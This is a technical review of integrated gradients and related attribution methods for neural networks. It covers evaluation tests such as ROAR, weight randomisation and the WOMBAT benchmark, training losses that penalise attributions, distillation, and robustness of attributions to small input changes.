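*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; current version 2026) reports a further bias in ROAR. Blurring a finished attribution map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a slight blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, and replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. For ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, the counts were 78 and 76.

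The shape of the deleted area explains much of this. On photographs of birds from the CUB-200 dataset, deleting a random half of the pixels left an accuracy of 71.0%, while deleting a single random rectangle of the same area left 28.2%. Neither deletion uses the model to choose pixels. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing block. Across the attribution methods, the scatter of the deleted pixels accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining.

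Song and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which each image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. A map that ranks the first pixel highest regardless of the model gets a perfect score, while a map that correctly shows when a model uses the second pixel instead scores lower.

This bias counts against integrated gradients, which produces speckled maps, and favours the squared version in the table, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects. But speckle can't fully explain a result below chance, since random deletion is scattered too. Another possible cause is that the deleted pixels trace the object, so the new network can infer the class from the pattern of holes. Song and colleagues credit Rong et al. (2022) with identifying this leak.

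ROAR therefore shows that the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest are not the ones a newly trained network needs most, but it doesn't show whether they mattered to the original network. Anyone who reports a ROAR or ROAD score should also report how scattered the deleted pixels were, as Song and colleagues recommend.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that keeps the input fixed and replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the attribution map at each stage. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned, so it is useless for finding faults in the model. A second test shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of the network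 trained on the true labels.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided back-propagation failed because it produced almost the same map however many layers were random. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of an Inception network, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the map for its photograph. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new attributions also stayed high, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When a network was trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the signs of the attributions changed but the digit could still be made out. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

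The outline of the photograph survives in the attribution map when the model's weights are randomized because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by its displacement, the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. With a black baseline, the displacement equals the pixel's brightness, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, an earlier version of this work, replied that the apparent failure came from the way of measuring. They examined a network trained on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black and get zero attribution from any network, given a black baseline. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. If a fraction z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest have unrelated positive values, the rank correlation is

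3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

For z = 0.8 this gives 0.98, even though the two maps have nothing in common except their blank pixels.

When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 once they randomized the output layer. Multiplying the same images by two sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, so brightness alone explained the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. The sum of the attributions also approached 0, which is not visible in a map rescaled to full contrast. Sundararajan and Taly noted that they had shown only that this evidence against the attributions was unsound, not that the attributions were trustworthy.

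*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported a similar result for an Inception network. The rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

### What a pass and a failure can hide

Later objections concern the randomisation test as a whole. Binder and colleagues prove that when the test compares maps using the structural similarity index, a common measure of how similar two images look, unrelated random maps get close to the best possible score. The test therefore favours noisy maps, including those produced by the erratic gradients described in the previous section. Passing the test shows that something in the map changed with the weights, but not that the original map was right.

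A faithful attribution method can also fail the test when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the patch blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, which has these connections, and found that the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Randomisation had changed the model less than it is meant to in this test, so the attributions should have changed less too.

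Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Even guided back-propagation passed on these tasks, because it highlighted the object that determined the label.

The test is most useful for ruling methods out. If an attribution barely changes when every weight is random, even after allowing for the displacement, it is unsuitable for debugging the model. The test cannot rank the methods that pass.

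### Models with a known answer

In *WOMBAT*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt about the model by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. These networks represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass information between neighbouring atoms layer by layer. Each one detects a single motif, a particular group of atoms, and made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, including many chosen because they resemble the motif. The correct attribution, to the atoms of the motif, is therefore known in advance.

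The baseline causes less trouble for molecules than for photographs. An atom with all its features set to zero can neither send nor receive information in these networks, so a baseline of zeros represents an absent molecule.

Matuszek and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it ranked motif atoms above the others, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They used two versions of each network's final step, one that takes the largest activation of any atom and one that levels off at 1 once an atom registers the motif.

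| Method | Largest activation | Levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

(The last three are methods designed for graph networks.)

The right-hand column shows the effect of saturation: at the actual molecule, the raw gradient is zero for every atom.

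With the other final step, integrated gradients has no advantage. If a network of this kind has no bias terms, doubling the input multiplies its output by a fixed power of two. The gradient then points in the same direction along the whole path from zero, so averaging it can't change the ranking. When a molecule contains several copies of the motif, all three gradient methods credit only the copy with the largest activation. For one motif, this lowered the score of integrated gradients to 0.870.

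Integrated gradients also made some errors where its average was 0.999. For one motif, its ranking was imperfect in about 15% of molecules. For another, it credited an irrelevant carbon atom more than some of the motif's atoms in two molecules. Fading in that carbon when the rest of the molecule is complete never changes the output. But on the straight-line path all the atoms fade in together, and while the motif is only partly present, the carbon can help push the network over its threshold.

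Matuszek and colleagues call this attribution unfaithful to the model. It is correct in a narrower sense, because the function does respond to the carbon at those points. But it responds only for molecules with fractional atoms, and these don't interest chemists.

They then exploited the weakness by building a second network for a motif that integrated gradients had handled perfectly. The new network had extra layers that checked that each atom had a neighbour and otherwise only passed information along. Its predictions for real molecules were the same, but integrated gradients now ranked the atoms perfectly for only 7.6% of those molecules, although its average score was still 0.97. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still get different attributions. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks' predictions differ on fractional molecules.

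A good result on WOMBAT shows that a method can recover this type of rule from this type of network. A bad result identifies a fault that can occur and its cause, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using the benchmark to rank methods. The benchmark also scores only how a method ranks atoms by absolute value, so it would not detect a wrong sign.

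Benchmarks with trained models are closer to practice but leave some doubt about which features the model uses. B-XAIC, a 2025 benchmark by Proszewska et al. that Matuszek and colleagues describe, has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks for which the relevant atoms are known. A network trained on these tasks may have learned a shortcut, so an attribution that misses the intended atoms could still correctly show what the network uses. Planted triggers, as in the backdoor benchmark mentioned earlier, reduce this doubt because the experimenter can add or remove the trigger and see whether the prediction changes.

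### Whether people decide better

An attribution can be faithful to the model and still not help the people who use it. In a 2019 study by Sayres et al., ophthalmologists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy using a model's predictions and heatmaps from integrated gradients. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, they graded more accurately with this assistance than an unassisted expert did. They took longer at first but became faster with experience, and their confidence rose, especially when they had both the prediction and the heatmap.

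However, accuracy fell for patients without the disease, possibly because a heatmap has a brightest region even for a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake that region for a sign of disease.

The overall gain may not come from the heatmaps, since a predicted grade is useful even without an explanation. To isolate the effect of the attribution, a study has to compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who see both. It should also report results for healthy and diseased patients separately, because a gain in one group can hide a loss in the other.

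Asking people whether they trust an explanation is easier but less informative. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 participants judged maps from differently trained image classifiers and found those from the paper's proposed training method more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, and the maps that Adebayo and colleagues obtained from networks trained on shuffled labels could look convincing too.

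### Why the tests disagree, and an order for running them

Integrated gradients scored below chance in ROAR, passed or failed weight randomisation depending on how signs were treated, and was nearly perfect on one version of WOMBAT. These results are compatible because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, randomisation tests whether the attribution map depends on the weights, and WOMBAT tests whether the method finds a rule that someone wrote into the network.

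A map's texture also affects its score. Blurred maps do well in ROAR, while noisy ones do well under randomisation when the score is structural similarity. A smooth method such as guided back-propagation can therefore fail the randomisation test but beat integrated gradients at deletion, as Binder and colleagues found, and both results can be correct. Dropping the signs of the attributions improved integrated gradients' result in ROAR but worsened it under randomisation.

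For someone who needs to decide whether to trust the attributions for a particular model, a sensible order starts with cheap tests that can rule a method out:

1. **Check the arithmetic.** Use the completeness gap and the individual attributions, as described earlier.
2. **Randomise all the weights.** This needs no training. Keep the signs, leave out features that equal their baseline values, and compare the remaining similarity with that of the displacement multiplied by random numbers.
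3. **Plant a known answer.** Train the same architecture on data in which a small mark determines the label. Remove the mark to confirm that the network relies on it, then see whether the attributions find it, using the baseline and display intended for the real model.
4. **Delete features from the real model.** Use more than one plausible replacement value, and include as controls random pixels, random blocks, an edge detector and a blurred copy of the attribution map. If the blurred copy wins, the score is partly measuring texture.
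5. **Test the people who will use it.** Compare their decisions without help, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and attribution together. Include cases in which the model is wrong.

Retraining isn't on this list because it tests the data, for example by showing which measurements a future model could do without. It also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

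## Putting integrated gradients into a training loss

If an attribution shows that a model relies on a watermark, a developer may want to train the reliance away. The general recipe is to minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × Ω(attributions)

The task loss is the usual measure of prediction error. Ω is the attribution penalty, which grows as the attributions depart from what the developer wants, and λ sets its weight. The penalty can take many forms, as long as its gradient can be computed. For example, it can push the attributions of certain features towards zero or encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions.

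### Penalising the raw gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the raw gradient. An annotator marks the features that should be irrelevant in each example, and the penalty is

Ω = Σᵢ (∂/∂xᵢ Σ_c log p_c)²

where i runs over the marked features of every example and p_c is the probability of class c. They shrank the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its decision.

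Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images the digit determines the patch's shade, but in the test images the shade is random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the patches marked as irrelevant, it did as well as the same network trained on ordinary digits, which scored 96%.

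The penalty can work with few annotations. On artificial images where two rules both gave the right answer, Ross and colleagues switched the network from one rule to the other by annotating about 5% of the examples. When every training batch included annotated examples, annotating 50 examples in total (0.2%) was enough.

Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data is risky, because those data usually contain the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss have similar magnitudes. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ left the network no better than guessing.

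Their procedure for cases without annotations trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model with those features penalised, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy.

### How saturation defeats the penalty

A model can satisfy a raw-gradient penalty and still use the forbidden feature. Suppose every training photograph either has a watermark (s = 1) or doesn't (s = 0), and a network computes

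h(s) = ReLU(2s − 0.5) − ReLU(2s − 1.5)

This function is 0 up to s = 0.25, rises to 1 at s = 0.75 and stays there. If the logit for "horse" is 8h − 4, the watermark alone moves the probability of a horse from 2% to 98%. But h is flat at both values of s that occur in the data, so the raw gradient for the watermark is always 0 there, and so is a penalty on that gradient. Integrated gradients, with an unmarked photograph as the baseline, attributes the whole change in the logit, 8, to the watermark. A penalty on this attribution can fall only if the logits with and without the watermark move closer together.

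Using summed log probabilities, as Ross and colleagues did, prevents softmax from hiding the feature when the model is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, or about 2% of it at p = 0.98. The slope of the summed log probabilities is 1 − 2p times the logit's slope, or −96% of it there. However, the sum's slope is always 0 at p = 0.5, so it hides the feature at that point. Neither version reveals the feature where the logit itself is flat, as in the watermark example.

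The penalty may have worked on Decoy MNIST because the patches came in ten shades. To use the patches without incurring the penalty, a network would have needed its output to be flat around every shade, whereas a watermark that is either present or absent requires only two flat regions. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that gradients can be 0 far from the decision boundary, but considered gradients the right tool for constraining the boundary itself.

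A penalty on integrated gradients can also miss a feature that the output depends on. A feature's attribution is zero when it equals its baseline value, and contributions of opposite sign along the path can cancel. In the earlier example, the right shoes got an attribution of 0 even though the output depended on them.

### One training step

A training step with a penalty on integrated gradients works as follows:

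1. Run a batch of examples through the network and compute the task loss.
2. For each example, choose a baseline and one or more points on the line to the input. At each point, compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the features.
3. Average the gradients, multiply by the displacement, and compute the penalty from the resulting attributions.
4. Differentiate the total loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

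The last step differentiates something that is already a derivative. For a single weight θ,

∂Ω/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂Ω/∂IGᵢ) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [average of ∂²F/∂θ∂xᵢ along the path]

For the model F = w·x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and w = 2, the slope for x₂ at position α is wα, which averages to w/2 = 1 over the path. Since x₂ changes by 1 from baseline to input, its attribution is also 1. If the penalty is the square of this attribution, its derivative with respect to w is 2 × 1 × 1 × ½ = 1. With penalty weight λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient descent step on the penalty alone moves w from 2 to 1.9. The gradient of the task loss also contributes to the update.

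Software does this by backpropagating through the gradient calculation in step 2, which avoids building the full table of second derivatives. The programmer has to tell it to record that calculation (in PyTorch, with `create_graph=True`). Otherwise the software treats the attributions as constants, and the penalty is included in the reported loss but doesn't affect any weights.

When a ReLU network is trained with a penalty on a logit's integrated gradients, the computed gradient of the penalty is 0 for every bias term, so the penalty adjusts only the weights. For example, if F = ReLU(x − b), with baseline 0, input 1 and b between 0 and 1, integrated gradients is 1 − b, so its derivative with respect to b should be −1. But the program averages the slopes at points on the path, and each slope is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change when b changes slightly. The computed derivative is therefore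 0, however many points the program uses. Smooth activation functions avoid this problem, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that replacing ReLU can make a network perform worse.

### Choices to make before training

Penalizing a logit's attributions also penalizes features like fur in the earlier example, which raised the cat and dog logits equally. Using the probability instead avoids this but may need more path points.

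Each integration step adds a gradient that the program must differentiate again. According to Erion and colleagues, Liu and Avci found in 2019 that a penalty on integrated gradients could make training 30 times slower, even when they backpropagated through only part of the network.

The baseline and any target attributions should normally stay fixed during the update. Text needs extra care because training also changes the word embeddings that the formula takes as input. Training can lower the penalty by moving a word's embedding towards the baseline, which weakens the word's influence in every sentence, not just the annotated ones. Erion and colleagues also turned off dropout, the random disabling of units during training, while computing attributions.

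A network can satisfy some penalties trivially. For example, it can make its attributions look smoother by shrinking them all, without changing any prediction. Erion and colleagues therefore divided each image's attributions by their standard deviation before applying the penalty. The program must also differentiate through this division, because treating the standard deviation as a constant would restore the incentive to shrink the attributions.

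A word's embedding has hundreds of entries, each with its own attribution. A common way to combine these into one score for the word is to take the length of the vector they form, which discards their signs. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which uses 50-step integrated gradients to evaluate its models, combines them this way and then sets negative scores to zero to exclude words that count against the predicted class. This last step has no effect because a length is never negative.

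### One baseline and one path point

Expected gradients greatly reduces the computation needed for training because it uses random samples. Erion and colleagues drew k baselines per example, each with one random position on the path, and found k = 1 sufficient for their image models. With k = 1, each training step needs only one extra gradient calculation, instead of one for every point on a full path. The baselines can be other examples from the same batch, so the program loads no extra data. On a VGG-16 network trained on photographs of skin cancer, expected gradients took nearly the same time and memory as Ross and colleagues' penalty.

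Erion and colleagues' justification is that the errors of single draws average out over many updates. This is exactly true only if the penalty is linear in the attributions. For a squared penalty, the average over draws is

E[a²] = (E[a])² + Var(a)

where a is the attribution from one draw. In the model w·x₁x₂, with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), one draw gives wα for x₂. The average penalty is then w²/3, while the penalty on the exact attribution is w²/4. Training therefore also reduces the variation in a feature's contribution between points on the path and between baselines.

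This helps when the model should ignore a feature, because positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel. But it distorts penalties that compare features with one another, although the distortion shrinks as the number of draws increases.

### Smoothness, gene networks and sparsity

Erion and colleagues tested three penalties that compare features, so nobody has to specify in advance which features matter. As a control, they also applied a penalty of the same form to raw gradients each time, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the attribution method.

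The first penalty adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. For CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues trained five networks per method. They tried 20 values of λ and kept the one that gave the smoothest attributions with accuracy within 10% of the unpenalised network's. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. On test images with strong random noise, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as the unpenalised ones. The raw-gradient control didn't match this improvement.

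The result depends heavily on how much accuracy one accepts losing. With λ ten times smaller, accuracy on clean images was 0.925, but the gain in robustness was modest, as was the gain from the raw-gradient penalty. On MNIST, with accuracy within 1% of the unpenalised network's, the raw-gradient penalty did about as well as expected gradients and lost less accuracy, scoring 0.989 on clean images, compared with 0.984 for expected gradients and 0.993 without a penalty. The comparison also lacks a network trained on noisy images, so it doesn't show that the penalty is a good way to gain robustness to noise.

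The second experiment predicted how the cancer cells of leukaemia patients respond to drugs. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, with separate patients for training and testing. A published network of gene interactions supplied the penalty:

Ω = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (āᵢ − āⱼ)²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and āᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i. The penalty therefore pushes linked genes towards similar importance. Erion and colleagues took a trained network and trained it with this penalty for five more epochs (passes through the data), using ten baselines per example. Over ten retrainings, the penalised network predicted drug response significantly better than the ordinary one (p = 0.002).

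Three controls gave no significant gain: a randomly rewired gene network (p = 0.23), the extra epochs without the penalty (p = 0.76), and the same penalty on raw gradients. The improvement therefore seems to need both real biological information and the better attributions. The most important genes in the penalised network also fell into about 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty is designed to spread credit among related genes.

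The third penalty favours sparse models, which rely on few features. It rewards a high Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

G = Σᵢⱼ |āᵢ − āⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ āᵢ), for n features

G is 0 when all features are equally important and 1 − 1/n when one of the n features gets all the credit. Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict from 118 features whether patients in an American health survey would be alive ten years later. Each network had only 100 patients for training and 100 for choosing λ. They repeated the experiment with 200 random selections of patients.

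The Gini penalty on expected gradients gave more accurate and sparser models than the standard penalties on weights (p < 0.0001). The same penalty on raw gradients increased sparsity but not accuracy. Penalising the sum of the absolute expected gradients also did significantly worse than the Gini penalty, so the improvement depended on both the attribution method and the form of the penalty.

### A shortcut for networks without bias terms

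*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* avoids both the long sum and the random draws by restricting the network. Suppose that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor:

F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side gives α times the slope at αx, and the right side gives α times the slope at x. Cancelling α shows that the two slopes are equal, so the slope is the same all the way along the line from zero to the input. Its average is therefore the raw gradient, and with a baseline of zero the displacement is xᵢ, which gives

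IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The paper calls this shortcut X-Gradient. It is exact and requires computing only one gradient. Multiplying by weights, applying ReLU, and taking averages or maxima all satisfy the scaling condition. Adding bias terms, the constants in a layer, breaks it, so a network built from these operations satisfies the condition once its biases are removed. The watermark function above flattens out only because of its constants, 0.5 and 1.5, and a network without biases can't saturate like this along a line from zero. Softmax also breaks the scaling condition, so the shortcut works for logits but not for probabilities.

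Removing the biases slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses, and how far the input times the raw gradient was from a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-five accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
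| Average relative difference with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Average relative difference without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper also repeated the survival experiment with the Gini penalty. X-Gradient produced more accurate models than the other methods that use a single gradient, including expected gradients with one baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match X-Gradient's accuracy and was slightly more accurate with more. However, those runs used the λ chosen for one baseline, so fewer baselines might have been enough with proper tuning.

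On a ResNet-50 with two images per batch, one training iteration took 0.0086 seconds and used 4.21 GB of memory with X-Gradient. With expected gradients and 32 baselines, it took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long, and used 14.57 GB. Computing 32 times as many gradients doesn't explain the whole difference in time, so the implementation probably contributed. The difference is much smaller when expected gradients uses one baseline, because it then also needs only one gradient. The test measured time and memory, not whether the penalty improved the network.

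The restriction has other drawbacks. The baseline has to be zero, and so does the logit there. In the survival data, zero is the average value of each feature, so a network without biases must give a patient who is average in every respect a 50% chance of survival, whatever the true rate. This wouldn't show up in the experiment's accuracy measure, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The scaling condition also excludes standard transformers, which use softmax inside the network. One benefit is that reducing an image's contrast doesn't change the predicted class.

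Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the shortcut on photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They annotated the objects with boxes, which take less work to draw than exact outlines. One of their loss terms extends Ross and colleagues' penalty to any attribution method and punishes credit outside the box. Another, which they propose, rewards the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, without requiring the model to use everything in it. To save time, they computed the attribution for only one randomly chosen class per image at each step. They also tested input times gradient, but on an ordinary ResNet-50, so its results differ from those for integrated gradients in the network used as well as the attribution method.

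### Language models, distillation and the missing control

Many later studies use integrated gradients for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 66 million parameters to match both the predictions and the word attributions of a teacher with 110 million. They scaled each set of attributions to the same length, because an untrained student's attributions are on a different scale from the teacher's. The student averaged 83.4 on the development data of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation.

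However, their main results use only one step, evaluated at the input itself, so the "integrated gradients" are the raw gradient times the displacement from a baseline of padding symbols. On two of the tasks they tried up to eight steps, and the scores fluctuated without consistently improving. The experiment is good evidence that matching attributions helps, but it gives no sign that averaging along the path does.

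*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify messages by what the customer wants. The training loss penalised the squared difference between the model's integrated gradients for each word and target scores that came partly from a larger language model. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5% on a set of banking questions, and from 70.3% to 85.0% on messages altered to contain misleading keywords.

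The second figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the study chose the misleading keywords using the same word scores that supplied some of the targets. Targets taken from an earlier copy of RoBERTa raised accuracy on the altered messages to 77.9%, so about half of the gain didn't require the larger model. The study compared different sources of targets, but it enforced them all with integrated gradients and had no raw-gradient control.

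Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation*, computed the teacher's attribution maps once, before training, and blended them into some of the student's training images, leaving the loss unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy was 91.43% with ordinary training, 92.01% with the maps, 92.29% with distillation and 92.45% with both. Adding the maps to distillation thus raised accuracy by only 0.16 points. The paper did not test maps made from raw gradients, so the gain might come from any map that roughly marks the object. A longer version, *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025), adds a comparison with attention transfer, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal activation maps.

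Researchers can easily test whether averaging gradients along the path helps. For a penalty, they can replace the path average with the gradient at the input, keep the displacement and the form of the penalty the same, and tune λ separately for each version. For blended images, they can make the maps with a single step at the input.

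## Training models whose attributions stay stable

The penalties in the previous section depend on a prior idea of what good attributions look like, such as which features are irrelevant or which genes work together. A weaker requirement is that attributions stay nearly the same when the input barely changes, but networks trained in the ordinary way often fail to meet even that.

### How little it takes to rearrange an attribution

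Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if an imperceptible change to an image can substantially alter it without changing the predicted label. They searched for such changes in 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the credit for the prediction to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate than the raw gradient or DeepLIFT. But even when they raised or lowered each pixel at random by 8 brightness levels out of 255, each of the three methods kept fewer than 30% of its 1,000 highest-credited pixels in the top 1,000.

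Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to curvature and to the number of inputs. In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so no change to the input can alter them. In a curved model, tiny changes to many inputs can add up. For a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum, they show that the relative change in the slopes grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares have a fixed total, that sum grows as the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the effect could be seven times as large. Consistent with this, they found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack.

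Studies of stability mostly use two measures. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that remain in the top k after the change. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

### Penalising the worst nearby change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, turned stability into a training objective. For each training input x, they consider every input z in which no feature differs from x by more than a small amount ε. They compute integrated gradients for the training loss ℓ, with x as the baseline and z as the input. The resulting attribution, IG(x, z), divides the change in loss between the two points among the features. The objective is

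ℓ(x) + λ × max over z of s(IG(x, z))

where s measures the size of the attribution. Their main choice for s is the sum of absolute values. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, search for the z that makes the penalty largest.
2. With z fixed, update the weights to reduce the whole objective.

The search takes most of the time. For handwritten digits, it used 40 iterations with 10 path points each, and the weight update used another 50 points. That makes about 450 gradients per image, and the program has to differentiate each of them again.

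Two simpler choices turn this objective into older training methods. First, let s be the plain sum and set λ to 1. By completeness, the attributions sum to ℓ(z) − ℓ(x), so the objective becomes

ℓ(x) + max over z of [ℓ(z) − ℓ(x)] = max over z of ℓ(z)

This is standard adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst nearby version of each input to protect its predictions from small malicious changes.

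Second, keep the absolute values but approximate the integral with a single step at x. Each attribution is then (zᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂ℓ(x)/∂xᵢ. The worst z moves every feature by the full ε, which gives

max over z of Σᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ| × |∂ℓ(x)/∂xᵢ| = ε × Σᵢ |∂ℓ(x)/∂xᵢ|

This penalizes the raw gradient of the loss. If z can instead be any point within straight-line distance ε of x, squaring the sum gives ε² times the sum of squared slopes, a penalty that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992.

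### Why a plain sum is too weak

Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a plain sum, so adversarial training can leave large attributions in place. Suppose the loss is

ℓ = 1 + 0.1 × sin(100(x₁ − x₂))

at the input (0, 0), and each feature can move by up to 0.1. If both features rise to 0.1, their difference stays at 0 and the loss doesn't change. But the slopes along the way are 10 and −10, so the features get attributions of 1 and −1. The sum is 0, while the sum of absolute values is 2. Since the loss can't rise by more than 0.1 anywhere, the penalty in adversarial training is only 0.1.

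The example only works if the loss rises and falls within the neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues prove that the two versions of the objective are identical for a one-layer network with a standard convex loss, because the worst z moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss and nothing cancels. The absolute values therefore matter most for deep networks, whose gradients can fluctuate over short distances.

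Even the stronger penalty doesn't directly limit what the stability tests measure. The tests compare the attributions for x and z, both computed from the same fixed baseline. These would differ by exactly IG(x, z) if the path to z passed through x, but integrated gradients uses a straight path from the baseline to each input. In the earlier example, |x₁ − x₂|, a tiny change in x₂ moved the attribution for x₁ from −1 to 1. Yet if this function is the loss and ε = 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.02, because the function's slope in either input is never steeper than 1.

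A later method avoids this mismatch by comparing the two attributions directly. Rank correlation isn't differentiable, so it can't serve as a penalty. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) uses cosine similarity instead, and proves that a higher cosine similarity between two attributions goes with a higher expected rank correlation. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Wang and Kong's loss as having three parts: the prediction error on the altered input, a penalty for any change in the predicted probabilities, and a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity.

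### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of their objective. IG-NORM adds the penalty to the ordinary loss, while IG-SUM-NORM adds it to the adversarial loss at z. The table compares IG-SUM-NORM with ordinary and adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and photographs of 17 kinds of flower (Flower). Top-feature overlap compares the top 1,000 features for Flower and the top 100 for the other datasets. The adversarial accuracy column gives accuracy under attacks on the predictions, and the last two columns give results under attacks on the attributions.

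| Data | Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Top-feature overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.176 |
| | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.242 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
| | Adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
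| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% | 0.679 |
| | Adversarial | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% | 0.752 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% | 0.768 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
| | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

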